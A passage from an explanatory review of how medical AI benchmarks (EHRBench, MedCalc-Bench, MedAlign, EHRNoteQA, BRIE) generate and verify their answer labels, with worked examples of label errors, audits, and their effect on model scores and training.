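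A program then translates both terms into UMLS concepts and looks for the pair in SemMedDB, a database of relations that software has extracted from the abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. It keeps the pair if SemMedDB meets three conditions:

- It contains a relation that supports the pair.
- It contains no negated version, such as "insulin does not treat hyperglycemia".
- It lists no conflict between the background events and insulin.

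The language model then suggests ten wrong options, and the program adds events sampled from the records, for up to 25 in total. For the insulin question, the candidates include magnesium sulfate, furosemide (a diuretic), ceftriaxone (an antibiotic) and metoclopramide (a drug for nausea). The program removes any that SemMedDB links to the hyperglycemia or to the background events. It rejects metoclopramide because of a "conflict", which Xie and colleagues do not explain. If fewer than three wrong options remain, the program discards the question.

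The finished question describes a patient with hyperglycemia, a tracheostomy and a hemothorax, and asks which treatment the patient is most likely to receive during the visit. The options are magnesium sulfate, insulin, ceftriaxone and furosemide. The published instructions to the language model allow only diagnoses as background in treatment questions, but a tracheostomy is a procedure, so either the example is simplified or the program does not always enforce the rule.

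Each verified pair becomes a template for up to 16 items: four versions with four answer options each, five versions with five options, six versions with six options, and one open-ended question. A language model rewords the scenario for each version, and a program reorders the options. The 960,067 items come from 62,786 templates, so one faulty template produces about 15 faulty items.

### What the filters removed

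| Task | Proposed pairs | Templates kept | Share kept | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 125,906 | 15,988 | 12.7% | 250,443 |
| Treatment | 137,676 | 28,229 | 20.5% | 450,501 |
| Prognosis | 202,166 | 18,569 | 9.2% | 259,123 |
| All | 465,748 | 62,786 | 13.5% | 960,067 |

Of the rejected pairs, about 81% had no support in SemMedDB, 12% were contradicted by a negated relation, 5% exceeded a limit of three templates per patient, and 2% had too few usable wrong options.

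Xie and colleagues reviewed 225 of the rejected pairs, 25 for each task in each database, and judged about 24% of them clinically plausible. If that share holds for all 402,962 rejected pairs, the filters rejected about 97,000 plausible pairs, more than they kept. Xie and colleagues accept this loss because they would rather discard a true pair than keep a false one.

That is a reasonable policy, but EHRBench measures only its drawback. The paper reports no similar review of the pairs that passed, by clinicians or anyone else, so the share of wrong answers in the finished benchmark is unknown.

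### What the knowledge base can confirm

The prescriptions table shows that the patient had an order for insulin, and SemMedDB indicates that insulin treats hyperglycemia in general. The insulin question also depends on the doctor having ordered insulin for this patient's hyperglycemia, which nothing in the process checks. Doctors also use insulin, together with glucose, to lower a dangerously high potassium level, so a patient with both problems could have received it for either reason.

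The reason for the insulin matters little in the multiple-choice versions, because insulin is in the record either way. It matters more in the open-ended version, which asks what led to the insulin and why. A language model wrote the reference answer, a short explanation that attributes the insulin to the hyperglycemia. A model being tested that answered "high potassium" would lose credit even if that was the true reason.

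The check is more useful for catching made-up medical claims. A small language model will sometimes generate a claim that a drug treats a disease when it doesn't, and a search of the literature should catch many of these errors. How many it catches depends on SemMedDB, which is itself the output of a program called SemRep.

Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues (2020), in *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, tested SemRep on 500 sentences from PubMed abstracts. They found that 69% of the relations it extracted were correct, and that it found 42% of the relations it should have found. Under stricter scoring, the figures were 55% and 34%. EHRBench's error rate is probably lower than these figures suggest, because a false relation causes an error only if the language model proposes the same pair.

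SemRep also relies heavily on wording. When it finds "for" between a therapy and a disease, it can record that the therapy treats the disease, as with "vertical banded gastroplasty for morbid obesity". The title of a failed trial can have the same form. The *SemMedDB Minimal Reference Ingest Guide (RIG)* from NCATS Translator, a US project that combines biomedical databases, lists the relation "treats or applied or studied to treat" instead of a plain "treats".

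EHRBench's matching rules add to the problem. For treatment questions, the program accepts relations such as "diagnoses" and "prevents" as well as "treats". From a sentence about an MRI scan that revealed a small stroke, SemRep extracts that MRI diagnoses the stroke. Under EHRBench's rules, this would support a claim that MRI treats the stroke. For diagnosis and prognosis questions, the program accepts a link between two conditions if SemMedDB lists them as coexisting.

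The program also gives a claim from one abstract the same weight as a claim from a thousand, because Xie and colleagues removed duplicate relations before the check. *SemaTyP*, a drug-discovery study that used the same kind of data, dropped every relation that SemRep had extracted only once, which reduced 39.1 million relations to 17.7 million. EHRBench has no stated minimum number of extractions. A single negated sentence is apparently enough to reject a pair, which puts well-studied treatments at a disadvantage because more papers discuss them.

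SemMedDB is also out of date. Its last update covers PubMed up to May 8, 2024, and maintenance ended that December, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *SemMedDB download* page. This matters little for EHRBench, whose records end in 2022, but a benchmark built from newer records would lose questions about newer drugs.

### When a wrong option is not wrong

In the insulin question, magnesium sulfate, ceftriaxone and furosemide count as wrong because they have no listed link to the patient's conditions. But the question asks which treatment is likely during the visit, not which one treats hyperglycemia. A patient with a tracheostomy and blood in the chest is probably in intensive care, where antibiotics, diuretics and magnesium are common. To answer correctly, a model has to guess that the question is about the hyperglycemia.

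The instructions to the language model forbid wrong options that appear in the patient's record, which helps. But the rule compares text, so a record that lists Lasix, a brand name of furosemide, might not block "furosemide" as a wrong option. In the diagnosis task, a supposedly wrong option can also be a condition that the patient has but the hospital never billed for.

SemRep's low recall makes these mistakes more likely. If SemMedDB lacks a true relation between an option and the patient's conditions, the filter keeps that option as a wrong answer, even though it may be acceptable. Missing relations also make the program reject true pairs.

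When the filter works, it makes the questions easier. Metformin also treats hyperglycemia, so the filter should remove it from the insulin question. A doctor often has to choose between two drugs that both treat the condition, but the model only has to pick the one that does from several that don't. Each question needs this filtering to have one defensible answer, but the questions then mostly test whether the model knows what a drug is for.

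### Results for 31 models

Each model answered 81,000 multiple-choice questions. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. EHRBench excluded HuatuoGPT-o1 because it had been used to help write the questions.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Prognosis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 80.1% | 60.6% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.9% | 80.1% | 58.3% | 69.4% |
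| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 68.4% | 79.1% | 54.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 59.7% | 73.5% | 48.8% | 60.6% |
| Average of all 31 | 55.0% | 69.3% | 46.7% | not reported |

Random guessing would score about 21% on this mix of questions. Xie and colleagues attribute the high treatment scores to drug labels and guidelines, which state what each drug is for, while links between diseases are less explicit. The easy wrong options probably also raise these scores.

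Medical models did no better than the general models they were adapted from, and some did much worse. Formatting explains part of the poor performance. Med42, a medical version of Llama 3, scored 36.5%, but the grader could not parse 25.3% of its answers.

### The case for scale

Xie and colleagues argue that expert-written questions are accurate but expensive, so benchmarks that rely on them usually contain only a few hundred questions. Language models can write any number of questions but make up facts. The method is meant to produce questions in similar volume while keeping some of the reliability of expert writing. It took about 560 hours on a high-end graphics chip, and the questions cover 752 broad categories of disease. The 20 most common categories account for about half of the questions, and the rest cover less common conditions.

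That breadth is useful to a researcher who wants to know how a model handles a particular disease, but the extra questions add little to an overall ranking of models. When Xie and colleagues gave ten models 180,517 questions instead of 81,000, average accuracy changed by only 0.15 points. They ran no model on the full set because of the cost. More questions reduce random error, but they don't correct mistakes the method makes every time.

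The counts by disease category contain a likely example of such a mistake. More prognosis questions fall under "other infections specific to the perinatal period" (4,047), which are infections of newborns, than under chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a very common lung disease. The matching program probably assigned ordinary adult infections to the newborn category. These categories serve only for counting, but the knowledge-base check also depends on matching terms to concepts automatically.

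Human review is possible on a large scale. For *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, medical experts reviewed and revised all 16,072 question-answer pairs, one expert per pair. EHRBench has about four times as many templates.

### What stable rankings show

Xie and colleagues cite the consistency of their results as evidence that the benchmark is reliable. GPT-5.2 had an average rank of 1.69 across 27 combinations of task, database and number of options. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same family, and average accuracy fell from 62.3% with four options to 52.0% with six.

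These patterns would also appear in a benchmark with many wrong labels. Suppose two models choose the best option 80% and 70% of the time, but 30% of the reference answers are wrong, and each model matches the wrong answer in 10% of those cases. Their scores would be 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59% and 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 52%. The better model would still score higher in every setting. Falling accuracy with more options is even weaker evidence, since the accuracy of random guessing also falls, from 25% with four options to 17% with six.

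The 27 settings are not independent. The versions with four, five and six options share templates, and every question went through the same language model and knowledge base. PROMOTE is a better test than a second MIMIC database because it is private and comes from another hospital system. The average score on PROMOTE was 55.5%, close to the 58.3% and 57.7% on the two MIMIC databases, which suggests that the results don't depend on one hospital or on models having seen the records before.

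Stable rankings show that the labels carry information, because random labels would not separate strong models from weak ones, but they are little evidence that the absolute scores are accurate. Xie and colleagues had three language models write questions about the same 400 patients, then tested six models on each set of questions. The order of the six hardly changed, but their average score was 64.7% on questions by the version of HuatuoGPT-o1 used for EHRBench, and 57.4% and 56.6% on questions by the other two. These gaps of 7.3 and 8.1 points are larger than the 4.8 points between first and eighth place in the main results.

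In another test, EHRBench added more of the patient's coded events to the scenario while keeping the questions and options the same. With two, four and six background events, Qwen3 (32B) scored 46.9%, 46.9% and 46.7%. The ranking of the six models did not change, which EHRBench takes as a sign of robustness. But if extra facts about the patient make almost no difference to the score, the answer probably depends mainly on the one condition that the knowledge base links to it.

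## Labels computed by a language model and later audited: MedCalc-Bench

EHRBench used a knowledge base to check links that a language model had proposed. In *MedCalc-Bench*, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model extract the inputs to a medical calculation from a patient text, and a script compute the reference answer. The benchmark tests whether models can calculate scores that doctors usually get from calculator websites, such as CURB-65, which rates the severity of pneumonia from a patient's age, breathing rate, blood pressure, blood urea and confusion.

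Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, later rechecked the test set and concluded that more than a quarter of its labels were probably wrong. They also measured how these errors affect models' scores and what happens when a model is trained on them.

MedCalc-Bench covers 55 calculators that are popular on MDCalc, a website for clinicians. Of these, 36 apply an equation and 19 add up points. The test set has 1,047 questions and the training set 10,053. For most equations, the grader accepts an answer within 5% of the label, but point scores and dates must match exactly.

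### Where the patient texts come from

Almost none of the texts are hospital records. Khandekar and colleagues searched a collection of about 180,000 public patient texts. Of these, 167,034 (93%) are summaries of case reports from medical journals, 12,893 are exam questions, and 215 come from competitions for search engines. Only about 30 of those 215 are summaries of real hospital records.

For 21 of the 55 calculators, the search found no usable text. Khandekar and colleagues added 20 artificial notes for each of these calculators, and these 420 notes make up 40% of the 1,047 test texts. A program generated some of them from templates, and people with medical training wrote the others. A template note can be as short as one sentence listing three opioids and their doses.

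Doctors write case reports for publication, usually about unusual patients and after the outcome is known. The texts are tidier than hospital notes and have fewer abbreviations. A builder could apply MedCalc-Bench's labelling method to hospital notes, but the error rates may differ.

### From text to label

The method has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 searched each text for 32 common items, such as weight, creatinine and a history of stroke. A text with at least one item that a calculator needs became a candidate for that calculator.
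2. GPT-3.5 judged whether the patient met MDCalc's conditions for using the calculator. The instructions told it to make an inference if it could not tell.
3. GPT-4 extracted the calculator's inputs. Khandekar and colleagues kept the text if it contained all the numbers and at least half of all the inputs.
4. A person with a medical background checked and corrected GPT-4's values for the test set. Nobody did this for the training set.
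5. A Python script, one for each calculator, computed the answer. If a text did not mention a yes-or-no finding, such as liver disease, the script assumed that the patient did not have it.

A sample output from step 1 shows how the extraction can fail. The text for a patient with hepatitis gives a total bilirubin of 7.93 mg/dL, but GPT-3.5 recorded "0.34 centimeters", which is the thickness of his gallbladder wall. It also recorded a systolic blood pressure of 110, although the text gives no blood pressure and 110 was his heart rate. This step only selected texts, so these errors may not have reached a label, but GPT-4 had a similar task in step 3.

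Only one person verified the extractions in step 4, which Khandekar and colleagues list as a limitation in the final version of their paper. They point out that people can disagree about descriptive inputs, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. With one reviewer, inter-rater agreement could not be measured. That reviewer checked the extracted values but not the scripts.

### Three phases of checking

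Ye and colleagues wanted to use as little of physicians' time as possible, so they let a language model do the first two phases.

In the first phase, five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro independently audited each existing label. Each copy received the text, the question, the label, the values GPT-4 had extracted and a description of how the script used them, and it could search the web for the correct scoring rules. Ye and colleagues counted a label as a likely error if at least four of the five copies found a clinically meaningful mistake. This flagged 279 of the 1,047 labels (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team picked seven of the flagged labels and agreed with the criticism each time.

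In the second phase, Gemini computed the answers from scratch. It received only the text and the question, so the old label could not influence it. It could search the web, run code and answer "unknown". Five copies again worked on each question, and a new label generally required four matching answers, though three were enough if a fourth was close. This produced new labels for 887 questions. The other 160 got none because the answers differed too much.

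Of the 887 new labels, 220 differ from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 are "unknown". These 286 make up 27.3% of the test set, and Ye and colleagues describe this figure as the minimum share of wrong labels.

In the third phase, Ye and colleagues ranked the disputed questions by how far the two labels differed, put those with an "unknown" at the top, and sampled 50 from the list. Three physicians, all co-authors of the study, calculated the answers themselves, in most cases without seeing either label.

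| Label | Agrees with the physician | 95% confidence interval | Average gap from the physician's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 50 (20%) | 11% to 33% | 72.7% |
| Recomputed | 37 of 50 (74%) | 60% to 84% | 20.1% |

The last column covers only questions with a numerical answer. It expresses each gap as a percentage of the mean of the two numbers.

### What the errors look like

One extraction error concerns a man with diabetes and dangerously acidic blood. The question asks for his albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure that helps doctors find the cause of the acidity. The formula subtracts chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, then adds 2.5 for each g/dL by which albumin, a blood protein, falls below 4. GPT-4 mistook his hemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL for albumin, and the script computed:

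136 − (101 + 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = 30 − 32.75 = −2.75

An albumin of 17.1 is physiologically impossible. The uncorrected gap of 30 is high, as expected in this patient, while the corrected gap of −2.75 makes no sense. His note gives no albumin value, so the correct response is to abstain.

Other labels are wrong because of errors in the scripts. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is, counted one component twice and so gave scores that were too high. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 scripts with medical sources, with help from language models, and found about 20 errors. In the script for the Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death from a patient's chronic diseases, the misspelling "liver_diease" meant that no patient received points for liver disease. Another script multiplied the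 dose of fentanyl patches, a strong opioid, by 0.13 instead of 2.4, understating the result about 18-fold.

Small errors at cutoffs also matter, because point scores must match exactly. Khandekar and colleagues print their script for the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which rates bleeding in the gut. The script gives a man one point for a hemoglobin just above 12 g/dL and three points just below, but none at exactly 12, where the published score gives one. A mistake in a script, like one in ClinicalBench's hand-written rules, recurs for every patient it applies to.

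Some questions have no sensible answer. One asks for a patient's sodium corrected for high blood sugar, but her glucose was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The script applied the formula anyway and changed the sodium value from 141 to 139.392. If a model replies that the correction does not apply, the grader marks the answer wrong.

The physicians' comments also describe questions with more than one defensible answer. Many texts follow a patient for weeks, and the question doesn't specify whether to score the first visit, the worst day or discharge. Official rules also change. To convert methadone doses above 60 mg a day to their morphine equivalent, older US guidance multiplied by 12, and current guidance multiplies by 4.7. A dose of 80 mg a day is therefore equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 376 mg under the current guidance. Some states still seem to use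 the older one.

### Weak points of the audit

Sending physicians the disputed questions made good use of their time. They found 40 wrong labels in 50 questions, whereas a random sample of 50 would have contained about 14 if 27% of the labels are wrong. When a physician's answer showed that Gemini had misread a scoring rule, Ye and colleagues also revised the new labels of other questions that used the same rule.

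The figures of 74% and 20% describe only the most disputed questions, not the whole test set. The share of wrong labels could also be lower than 27.3%. The physicians sided with the original label on 10 of the 50 questions, so some of the 286 disputed labels are probably right. If the same share of all 286 is right, about 229 are wrong, or 22% of the test set.

The count leaves out any errors in the 601 questions on which the old and new labels agree and the 160 that got no new label, because no physician checked them. If 5% of the first group and a third of the second were wrong, the total would rise to about 312, or 30%. Checking a small random sample of the agreed questions would have narrowed this range. If physicians had checked 60 of them and found no errors, the error rate among all 601 would very probably be below 5%.

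The phases also define errors differently. In the second phase, a score of 3 instead of 4 counts as a wrong label. In the third, a difference of one point from the physician counts as agreement if the physician's score is below 20. Some original labels counted as agreeing may therefore still be a point off, and in those cases a model that gave the physician's exact answer would be marked wrong.

Only one physician reviewed each question, so nobody knows how often two physicians would have reached the same number. On 13 of the 50 questions, the recomputed label differs from the physician's answer. Some of these differences may come from physician error and others from ambiguous questions.

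Gemini did the work in both of the first two phases. A majority vote among five copies removes random errors, but not a misreading that all five share, so the similar totals of 26.6% and 27.3% are weak confirmation. Better support comes from Krohn-Grimberghe, who used other models and compared the scripts with published formulas. Ye and colleagues also mention an earlier clinician review that recommended removing 10.3% of the test questions. This figure is much lower, but removing a question is more drastic than correcting its label.

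### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a share d of the labels is wrong, and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the label. If the model is right 90% of the time, its score is

0.9 × (1 − d)

With d = 0.27, this gives 66%. A perfect model would score 73%. The errors also narrow the gaps between models, as in the EHRBench example.

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 questions with new labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. Because 32% of the original labels on these questions are disputed, the formula predicts that a model that is right 90% of the time would score 29 points lower against the original labels. The actual difference was probably smaller because the disputed questions are harder, and because models sometimes repeat the mistake in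 the label.

Repeating the label's mistakes can even reverse a ranking. Take two invented models, again with 27% of the labels wrong:

| Model | Right where the label is right | Repeats the label's mistake | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 0.73 × 90 + 0.27 × 20 = 71.1% |
| B | 95% | never | 0.73 × 95 = 69.4% |

Model A scores higher although it makes more mistakes. This could happen if A resembled the model that wrote the labels, or had trained on labels with the same errors. For the same reason, grading on Gemini's recomputed labels may favour models that interpret the questions as Gemini does.

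### Why rare conditions suffer most

The effect of a label error also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a program labels 10,000 radiology reports for a condition that 1% of the patients have. It finds all 100 true cases and correctly marks 99% of the other 9,900 as negative (a specificity of 99%), but it wrongly marks the remaining 99 as positive. The answer key then contains 199 positive cases. A perfect detector would find only the 100 true cases, so its measured sensitivity (recall) would be 100 / 199, or about 50%.

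The labels in this example are 99% accurate overall, yet they halve the score of a perfect detector. With the same specificity, commoner conditions suffer less:

| Share of patients with the condition | True cases in 10,000 | False positive labels | Measured sensitivity of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 5% | 500 | 95 | 84% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 80 | 96% |

A perfect detector's measured sensitivity equals the precision of the labels, because among the cases labeled positive it flags only those that are truly positive. Builders can estimate this ceiling by having experts check a sample of the positive labels.

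*BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* describes a program that labeled X-ray reports for 14 categories. Two radiologists reviewed its labels for 1,000 randomly chosen reports. The precision of the positive labels was 100% for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), 88.9% for pneumonia, 73.8% for lung lesions and 66.7% for edema (fluid in the lungs). Measured against the program's labels, a perfect detector of lung lesions would have a sensitivity of about 74%. The estimates for rare findings are imprecise because the 1,000 reports contain few of them.

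Labels can also make a model look better than it is, if both miss the same cases. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of programs that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, works out a scenario in which a dentist's reading of an X-ray serves as the label:

true sensitivity = Se × H + (1 − Sp) × (1 − H)

Here Se and Sp are the program's sensitivity and specificity measured against the dentist's labels, and H is the share of diseased teeth that the dentist finds. If the dentist finds 60% of them and the program scores 90% on both measures, the program finds 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the diseased teeth. The formula assumes that the program treats the teeth the dentist missed like any other tooth labelled healthy. A program that recognized some of them would find more of the diseased teeth.

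### Training on wrong labels

Developers also use benchmark labels to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, and a program rewards the answers that match the label. Ye and colleagues tested how much label quality matters in this process. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on the same 4,593 questions with the same settings. One copy received rewards for matching the original labels, and the other for matching Gemini's recomputed ones.

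For each question, the model wrote eight answers. An answer earned 0.1 for a readable format and 0.9 for matching the label. Training made answers that earned more than the average of the eight more likely, and the others less likely. When a label is wrong, a correct answer earns only 0.1 while one that repeats the mistake earns the full reward, so the model learns to repeat the mistake.

Before training, both copies answered 28% of the 50 physician-labelled questions correctly. The table shows their accuracy after training, with a range where Ye and colleagues tested two settings for how the model samples its answers.

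| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on recomputed labels | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions answered by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 |
| 887 questions with recomputed labels | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified, a later version | 61.6% to 62.3% | 63.0% to 64.2% | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| MedCalc-Bench v1.2, a later version | 62.9% to 63.0% | 63.1% to 64.1% | 0.2 to 1.1 |
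| MedQA, medical exam questions | 78.2% | 78.4% to 79.2% | 0.2 to 1.0 |

The 13.5-point difference, about seven questions, is the cleanest comparison with human judgment, but it comes from the questions on which the two sets of labels differ most. Its confidence interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, seems to reflect how much accuracy varied between versions of the models saved late in training. It does not cover the much larger uncertainty from having only 50 questions.

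The test that produced the 8.7-point difference favours the copy trained on recomputed labels, because the same Gemini method produced both its training labels and the answer key. On the three tests whose answers came from elsewhere, that copy also scored higher, but by less than 2 points on each, and its advantage in a combined analysis was 0.9 points. Better labels therefore helped, mainly on the kinds of question where the original labels were wrong. Ye and colleagues tested only one small model, and larger models may respond differently.

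### Later versions

MedCalc-Bench versions 1.1 and 1.2 came out in November 2025. Another version, MedCalc-Bench Verified, followed in December and was still being edited in January 2026. Version 1.2 has 1,100 test questions and, according to Ye and colleagues, replaced about 70% of the original test questions and annotations. The release notes mention corrected scripts and replaced texts, but do not explain in detail how the new labels were chosen and checked.

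The version has a large effect on scores. Ye and colleagues ran two Claude models from 2025 on both versions, to find out which one Anthropic, their developer, had used for the results it published in January 2026:

| Model | Anthropic's published score | Original version | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

Anthropic probably used the original version, since its figures are closer to the results on that one. Changing the version alone raised Sonnet 4.5's score by 18 points. Better labels probably explain part of the gain, but most of the questions changed too, and the new ones may be easier. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) cites the audits as its reason for using the corrected release and keeping to one version throughout.

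The Verified version still contains errors. Krohn-Grimberghe ran GLM-4.6V on its 1,100 questions, then ran GPT-5.2, a stronger model, on the 198 that GLM-4.6V failed. GPT-5.2 solved 140. Krohn-Grimberghe examined the other 58, attributed 29 failures to the model and 19 to the labels or the grading, and found 10 too ambiguous to decide. In ten of the 19, the script for APACHE II, a score for the severity of illness in intensive care, left out the points for chronic disease because two parts of the program used different names for the same input. The 19 are a minimum, because Krohn-Grimberghe did not look for wrong labels among the questions that the models passed.

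Even with correct labels, much of the benchmark's difficulty comes from remembering formulas, which doctors look up. When Krohn-Grimberghe added each calculator's formula and scoring rules to the prompt, GLM-4.6V's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe recommends supplying the formula and scoring the extracted values separately from the final answer. That would also make a mistake like the albumin of 17.1 easier to find, because the answer key would include the wrong input, not just a plausible-looking score.

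## Clinicians validate a question generator: BRIE

Physicians rechecked MedCalc-Bench after other researchers had published scores on it. Other benchmark builders involve clinicians from the start. Some ask them to write the questions and answers, which is slow, and others ask them to edit a language model's drafts. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) had Stanford physicians review a question generator's output once, then ran the generator on new patients without further review, in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*.

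### Clinicians write the test: MedAlign

For *MedAlign*, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) asked 15 Stanford clinicians from seven specialties what they would want an AI assistant to do with a patient's record. The clinicians typed their requests into an online form without seeing any patient's data. Removing near-duplicates left 983 requests. About 68% were requests to find or summarize something in the record, and only 17% resembled licensing-exam questions.

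To match requests with real patients, Fleming and colleagues ran a keyword search over the records of 77,200 patients for the 407 requests that apply to patients in general. For 303 of them (74%), at least one of the top five records was suitable. Clinicians wrote answers to these 303, using the records of 276 patients. The other 680 of the 983 requests have no reference answer.

Fleming and colleagues cite earlier work in which reading a record to answer questions about one patient could take more than 30 minutes. At that rate, the 303 answers would have taken about 150 hours. Clinicians also disagree about what makes a good answer. When they ranked the same six models' replies, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

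### Clinicians edit a model's drafts: EHRNoteQA

Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to draft *EHRNoteQA*. It wrote a question, an answer and four wrong options for each of 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients, based on one to three of the patient's discharge summaries. Three clinicians then removed 38 questions, leaving 962. They rewrote 206 of these, changed 338 answers (35%) and replaced 966 of the wrong options. Some answers changed only because the question had changed, so fewer than 35% of the original answers may have been wrong.

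According to Kweon and colleagues' dataset page, the published data list only one clinician per question, so there is no measure of inter-rater agreement for these edits.

GPT-4 also graded all 27 tested models, including itself, and ranked first, with 97.2% on the multiple-choice questions about shorter records. To check the benchmark, Kweon and colleagues had clinicians grade 19 models' answers to questions written by other medical experts. The clinicians' ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.78 with the ranking on EHRNoteQA, compared with 0.67 for emrQA. GPT-4 was not among the 19 models, so this check cannot show whether it benefited from having drafted the test.

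### How BRIE makes a question

The Benchmark for Retrieving Information in EHRs (BRIE) simulates a doctor searching a patient's old notes during admission. The tested model may use only notes written before the admission note (the History and Physical). Cahoon and colleagues used de-identified Stanford records of adults with at least 100 earlier notes. MIMIC-IV would not have worked because it has no admission notes.

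Gemini 2.5 Pro did the writing in four steps:

1. It split the earlier notes into single facts, each with a date. If a note mentioned a fall "last week", it worked out the date from the date of the note.
2. It removed duplicates, which are common because staff copy old text into new notes. "Patient has hypertension" and "History of high blood pressure" count as one fact. If two facts contradicted each other, it kept both.
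3. It read the remaining facts together with the admission note and wrote 15 questions with answers, each linked to the facts that support it. It also reworded each question to sound like a doctor's.
4. It chose the ten best questions for each patient.

The admission note shows which questions matter for this stay, but every answer has to come from the earlier facts. For example, one question asks for the most recent bone marrow biopsy of a patient with a history of myelofibrosis (scarring of the bone marrow). A model has to find the biopsy report among the patient's notes, and the median patient has 400.

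Doctors write the admission note after reviewing the chart and examining the patient, so questions based on it favour what the doctor had already thought of. An old drug reaction that the doctor overlooked is less likely to become a question, although finding it would be especially useful. The fact list also limits the reference answers, because they cannot include any fact that Gemini missed in the first step.

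### What the physicians checked

The generator wrote 750 questions for 75 patients. Cahoon and colleagues dropped 75 questions with incomplete reviews, which left 675 questions from 63,878 notes of 68 patients. Fifteen physicians did the reviewing, with access to the full chart. Two of them independently judged each question, its answer and its supporting facts on 14 criteria, including these:

| Criterion | Share that passed |
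|---|---|
| Question is clinically relevant | 83.7% |
| Question is consistent with the chart | 97.8% |
| Question is naturally phrased | 73.3% |
| Answer is consistent with the chart | 92.0% |
| Answer is complete | 89.8% |
| Answer contains only relevant information | 94.2% |
| Supporting facts back up the answer | 88.0% |

Phrasing scored lowest, even though the generator had already reworded each question. Models tend to write longer questions than doctors do. *TIMER* (2025), a study of questions about long patient records, found that the median model-written instruction was about 60% longer than the median instruction in MedAlign. Doctors' short questions are often vaguer, so a model that answers the long version well may misread the short one.

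The two reviewers disagreed about completeness for 116 of the 675 questions (17%), so both could have called the answer complete for at most 83%. The shares in the table, such as the 89.8% for completeness, therefore do not show how often both reviewers approved.

### One favourable reviewer was enough

To make the final benchmark, Cahoon and colleagues filtered the questions in stages:

| Stage | Questions left |
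|---|---|
| Two complete reviews | 675 |
| Question consistent with the chart | 660 |
| Question clinically relevant | 550 |
| At least one reviewer accepted the answer | 508 |
| Both reviewers accepted the answer (not required) | 308 |

BRIE contains the 508. For 200 of them (39%), one of the two physicians did not accept the reference answer.

The reviewers also agreed little on the answers. Of the 550 relevant questions, they agreed on 350 (64%), both accepting the answer to 308 and both rejecting the answer to 42. On average they accepted 74% of answers, and two reviewers accepting at that rate would agree on about 62% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.05. Gwet's AC1, which tends to be higher when most items pass, is 0.41.

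The reviewers may have disagreed because they applied different standards, or because the faults were so hard to spot that each reviewer caught different ones. Cahoon and colleagues read 50 of the disputed answers and found mostly differences of taste about how much detail to include, which they thought unlikely to affect care. If they are right, the rule does little harm. But if many faults were hard to spot, both reviewers probably missed some in the 308 answers they accepted.

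A third physician settled disputes about whether a question was relevant, but not about whether an answer was right. Sending the 200 disputed answers to a third physician, as the MedCalc-Bench auditors did with disputed labels, would have taken less than a sixth as many readings as the original review.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the opposite rule in *LiveClin*, a benchmark made from published case reports, and rejected every question with a potential flaw. A strict rule gives a cleaner answer key, but it can remove questions whose answers are debatable because the medicine itself is unsettled.

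### Fact recall and fact precision

BRIE's answers are free text, so the grader compares facts instead of wording. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, splits the reference answer and the tested model's reply into single facts and decides which match.

fact recall = reference facts found in the reply / all reference facts

fact precision = reply facts found in the reference answer / all reply facts

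Suppose a question is about a patient's earlier reaction to heparin, a blood thinner. The reference answer has four facts: heparin lowered her platelets in 2021, doctors stopped it, they switched her to argatroban, and her platelets recovered. The model's answer has five facts: the first two from the reference answer, plus that she was in hospital for a hip replacement, that she had a clot in her leg, and that she now takes apixaban.

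Two of the four reference facts appear in the reply, so recall is 50%. Two of the five facts in the reply appear in the reference answer, so precision is 40%. The other three may all be true, so low precision doesn't show that the reply contains made-up facts. The reply leaves out argatroban, the drug a doctor would most want to know about if the patient needed a blood thinner again. Both measures count every fact equally, and Cahoon and colleagues leave weighting by clinical importance to later work.

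A model loses precision when it reports a fact that the reference answer omits, and loses recall when it leaves out something irrelevant or invented that the reference answer contains. Reviewers disagreed about completeness for 116 questions, about consistency with the chart for 41, and about relevance for 32. The rule for keeping questions therefore probably distorts precision more than recall.

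The grader is also instructed to treat events within about two weeks of each other as the same episode of care, so a reply with a date that is a week off can get full credit. Two people checked 50 replies by hand. For recall, their kappas with the grader were 0.51 and 0.60, and their kappa with each other was 0.61. For precision, all three values were between 0.74 and 0.79.

### Omissions and inventions

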